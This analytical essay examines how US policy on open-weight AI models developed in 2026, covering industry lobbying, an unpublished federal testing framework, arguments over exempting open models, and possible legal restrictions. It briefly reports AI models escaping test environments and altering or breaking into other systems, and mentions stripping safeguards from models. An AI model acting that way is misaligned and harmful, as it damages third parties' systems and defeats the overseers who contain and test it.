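On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The original 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips.

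A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 signatories. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had joined by then, but not Anthropic. The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

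The letter doesn't mention the plan, although two of those requests closely resemble its recommendations. This counts against the idea that the plan gave opponents of restriction a useful text to cite. More than 250 companies were lobbying an administration that had formally endorsed their position a year before, yet they argued from competition, cost and national leadership. They may have thought it tactless to remind officials of their own words, or assumed that everyone in Washington knew them.

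The list of signatories gives slightly more support to the idea that endorsement creates dependants. Reflection and Arcee, the two American developers working with the Energy Department on open models, both signed, but Ai2, which received the largest federal award for open models, did not. Most of the other signatories are software, chip, cloud and investment companies that were using or selling open models for their own reasons.

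Many start-ups depend on open models because the models are cheap. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a founder who cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing, and a company called Lindy that replaced Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash. This dependence makes restriction politically harder. But Chinese developers created much of it by giving good models away, and the plan had little influence on their decisions.

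The plan itself has given companies relatively little to depend on. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations in August. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54, and that most of the evidence was guidance, requests for information, programme announcements and similar documents. The Energy Department's work on Genesis-Science-1 is an exception. If the department comes to rely on an open model for its research, a general restriction on open weights would hurt part of the government. But that project began under a separate order, and the model wasn't finished in 2026.

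Start-ups lobbied too. The Little Tech Association, a new trade group, wrote that denying American companies access to models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, called for an end to "the Kimi Panic" and accused the leading closed developers of asking the government to eliminate their competition.

The *Times* likewise reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. In public, both opposed a general ban. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was clearly against one, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can oppose a blanket ban and still favour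 narrower measures that happen to help it.

### Kratsios cites the plan

After the letters, Kratsios gave an interview to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had helped organise the industry's campaign. Rumours had spread that the White House was preparing an order against open weights in general. MindStudio's *What Is the White House's AI Action Plan?* reports that Kratsios responded that the White House's position had not changed since the plan, whose opening chapter commits the government to supporting both open and closed models. Summify's *Michael Kratsios*, a machine-made summary of the same interview, also says he pointed to the July 2025 strategy.

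The clearest case of anyone using the plan as a commitment came from the head of the White House's science office, who presented support for open models as settled policy. That made the policy more embarrassing for the administration to abandon. If it restricted American open weights now, someone would have to explain why the policy had changed.

But he made the statement after officials had begun to retreat under pressure from industry, so it doesn't show that the plan caused the retreat. His claim that the alarm rested only on rumour also fits badly with the reporting by Axios and the *Times*, unless he meant that officials had discussed restrictions without adopting any. In the same interview he called public pushback from founders a useful check on Washington, which credits the lobbying more than the plan.

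### The August testing framework left open models out

On 4 August officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that Trump's June order had called for, but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It also contains a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

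The exemption might not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the next day that officials were considering extending the framework to open models and had told the companies so. She also reported that Huang had met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before. If both reports are right, the administration exempted open models but kept the option of including them later.

The exemption is a better test of the plan's influence than the July debate, because it covers American models. It also went further than the plan required. The plan asked CAISI to test frontier systems and made no exception for open ones, so someone who wanted the framework to include open models could also have cited the plan. The framework's text is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it refers to the plan.

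Leaving out Chinese models also made practical sense, because a voluntary review depends on companies wanting to please the US government, and Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to do so. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. That doesn't explain why the administration left out Meta, Nvidia and Reflection.

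### Should open models be exempt from testing?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the exemption short-sighted. He opposes banning open models but argues that ordinary use of a model creates the same risks whether or not its developer publishes the weights. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in asking Meta to have the closed version reviewed but not the open one. He adds that security researchers also saw Kimi K3 escape its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

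Reviewers can test an open model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer to the usual objection, that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, than the one MacCarthy gives. He argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, but the developer of a closed model can still withdraw the altered version.

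Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli argues that a test of a closed model describes what customers will get because one company controls the system, whereas an open model turns into thousands of altered versions. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still give users a misleading impression of official approval. Oktenli adds that compulsory reviews would burden small American developers more than large ones, and that China would benefit from the delay.

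Oktenli wants systems tested where people use them, because a model connected to passwords, a web browser and a live network can do harm that a file on a website can't. He also wants open developers to publish repeatable tests, along with file fingerprints that let users confirm which version they have. He defends the exemption by citing the June order and a presidential memorandum on national security, not the plan.

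Oktenli is right that passing a test is weak evidence about the altered versions that follow. But testing the finished system works only for operators who cooperate, and a criminal won't submit a hacking agent for review. For dangerous capabilities, rather than ordinary accidents, a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because after an open release there is no second chance to act on a bad result.

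A capability threshold would answer much of the objection about small companies, because most American open models of 2026 were well behind the best closed ones and would have fallen below any sensible threshold. A release like Amazon's Ergo, which beat GPT-5.5 on coding, is a harder case. As Axios described the framework, Amazon did not have to offer Ergo for review before publishing it in December.

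Some critics also think the exemption works against American interests. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. MacCarthy would use access to the American market as leverage. He had argued in Just Security ten days earlier that every model, Chinese or American, should have to pass safety tests to enter that market.

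### From September to December

The administration remained publicly friendly to open models in the autumn. At a G20 meeting in September, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government would take a heavier hand in regulating AI releases, imports and exports. "No, the opposite," he replied, according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). He compared Chinese open models to students who learn from American teachers and so can never take the lead. This reason for not worrying about Chinese models is unrelated to any promise made in 2025.

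The framework remained unpublished. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models it covered. By calling it a "de facto" licensing system, Conner suggested that developers couldn't really refuse. MacCarthy had also suggested this in August, because a company that declined might expect a directive like the one Anthropic received.

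On 2 December the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, stressing benefits such as lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It had set out a fuller position in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026). There its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, didn't mention the AI Action Plan, but she asked agencies to buy software on its merits, whether or not it uses open models. She also wanted the law to hold organisations responsible for how they use a model rather than for how its developer released it.

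| Event in 2026 | Outcome or request | Did those involved cite the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| executive order, 2 June | no mandatory licences under its review section | not in the order |
| directive to Anthropic, 12 June | 18 days of controls on two closed models | not in Anthropic's statement |
| debate over Chinese models, July | officials backed away from a ban | Kratsios did, afterwards |
| industry letter, 24 July | no "premature restrictions" | no |
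| senators' letter, 3 August | a public legal framework for restrictions | no |
| testing framework, 4 August | open models exempt for now | unknown, the text is secret |
| BSA's appeals, August and December | continued access to open models | not in August |

### Better explanations for the lack of restrictions

Lobbying explains the timing best. Officials were discussing a ban in mid-July, companies objected loudly for about two weeks, and by early August the administration had exempted open models from its framework. Both the *Times* and MacCarthy link the exemption to the lobbying. Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to lobby even without the Action Plan, and had direct access to the president. It also launched an alliance for open security tools, which grew from a handful of members to more than 230.

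Fear of China was probably the main reason officials were receptive. In the U.S. Senate letter, the senators complained that unpredictable restrictions on American models were pushing customers towards Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June directive. Supporters of open weights made a similar argument. An August article in Just Security said that shutting down American releases would redirect the global spread of open AI towards Chinese models, and Brookings warned that rules penalising open weights would hand leadership to other countries.

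An article in Lawfare disputes the assumption behind these warnings, that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. China's draft export controls in October supported that objection, at least on paper. But the fear could influence officials even if they were wrong about China. The same fear also motivated the plan, so it could have led to both the endorsement in 2025 and the reluctance to restrict in 2026, without the endorsement causing the reluctance.

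Diplomacy and bureaucracy also played a part. The *Times* found that industry officials expected no harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department's export bureau was adding few companies to the Entity List, which many saw as part of a wider inability to issue new rules. The bureau might therefore have failed to restrict Chinese models even if everyone in the White House had wanted it to.

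Free-speech law explains less of what happened in 2026, but it could matter a lot in court. The First Amendment makes it difficult for the government to require permission before someone publishes. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that export licences for encryption code violated it, though the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The panel's reasoning may not extend to model weights, because programmers read and discuss source code, but a person can't learn much from reading billions of weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. That would probably mean short deadlines and a quick decision by a judge.

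American export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can already obtain, a gap that predates the plan. The Biden administration's 2025 controls on model weights excluded published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises that exclusion for leaving most open development uncontrolled. The Commerce Department could in principle write a rule covering published weights, but until it does, the tool it used against Anthropic doesn't apply to open models.

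These explanations suggest that the plan played a modest role. Without it, the companies would have lobbied the same advisers with the same arguments about China, and would probably have won. The plan gave officials who already favoured open models a policy to cite, and may have encouraged the administration to treat theft as the offence. These effects might have decided the outcome if the contest had been closer.

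### What the government could still restrict

The government has its best opportunity to restrict a model before publication, because the weights are still private and an American developer is subject to American law. Congress could require tests for models above some level of capability and give an agency power to delay or stop a release. The senators asked for a statute, though mainly to make restrictions predictable. Without one, the administration can only invite companies to cooperate or pressure them with powers meant for other purposes.

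Once a model's weights are published, hosting companies are the easiest to regulate. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A law could make those companies remove a dangerous model and refuse to run it. He accepts that determined people would still find copies, but compares this to other contraband, which bans reduce but don't eliminate. The comparison works better for ordinary companies and casual misusers than for a hacking group, which needs only one copy and a server abroad.

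Federal agencies can also refuse to buy products built on particular models, which requires little new law and could influence many contractors. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure were "slower and more durable" than a ban. These measures can discourage American businesses from using Chinese models, but they don't stop criminals from using them.

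The Entity List is less useful against open weights than people suggested in the July debate. It mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, although Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off American access. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, but Hugging Face still ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's models.

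Broader sanctions would face another legal obstacle, because the emergency powers behind most of them don't let the president block imports of "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they stopped restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because training a new model takes thousands of advanced chips and even running the largest open models takes a cluster. The government had been slow here too. Malay Mail reported that the export bureau promised in early 2025 to replace Biden's rule on AI chips, but by June 2026 it had not done so and wasn't enforcing the old rule. Chinese companies outside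 China may have been able to buy chips as a result.

Prosecutors can charge people who misuse AI models, whether the models are open or closed. Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. Prosecution helps only when investigators can identify the attacker and bring them to court.

None of these measures would retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Export controls on open models would also end open access, because developers would have to check who their users are, as another article in Just Security notes. The controls would do little about misuse in the United States. So if the American releases since 2025 have made restriction harder, it is mostly because the weights are now public.
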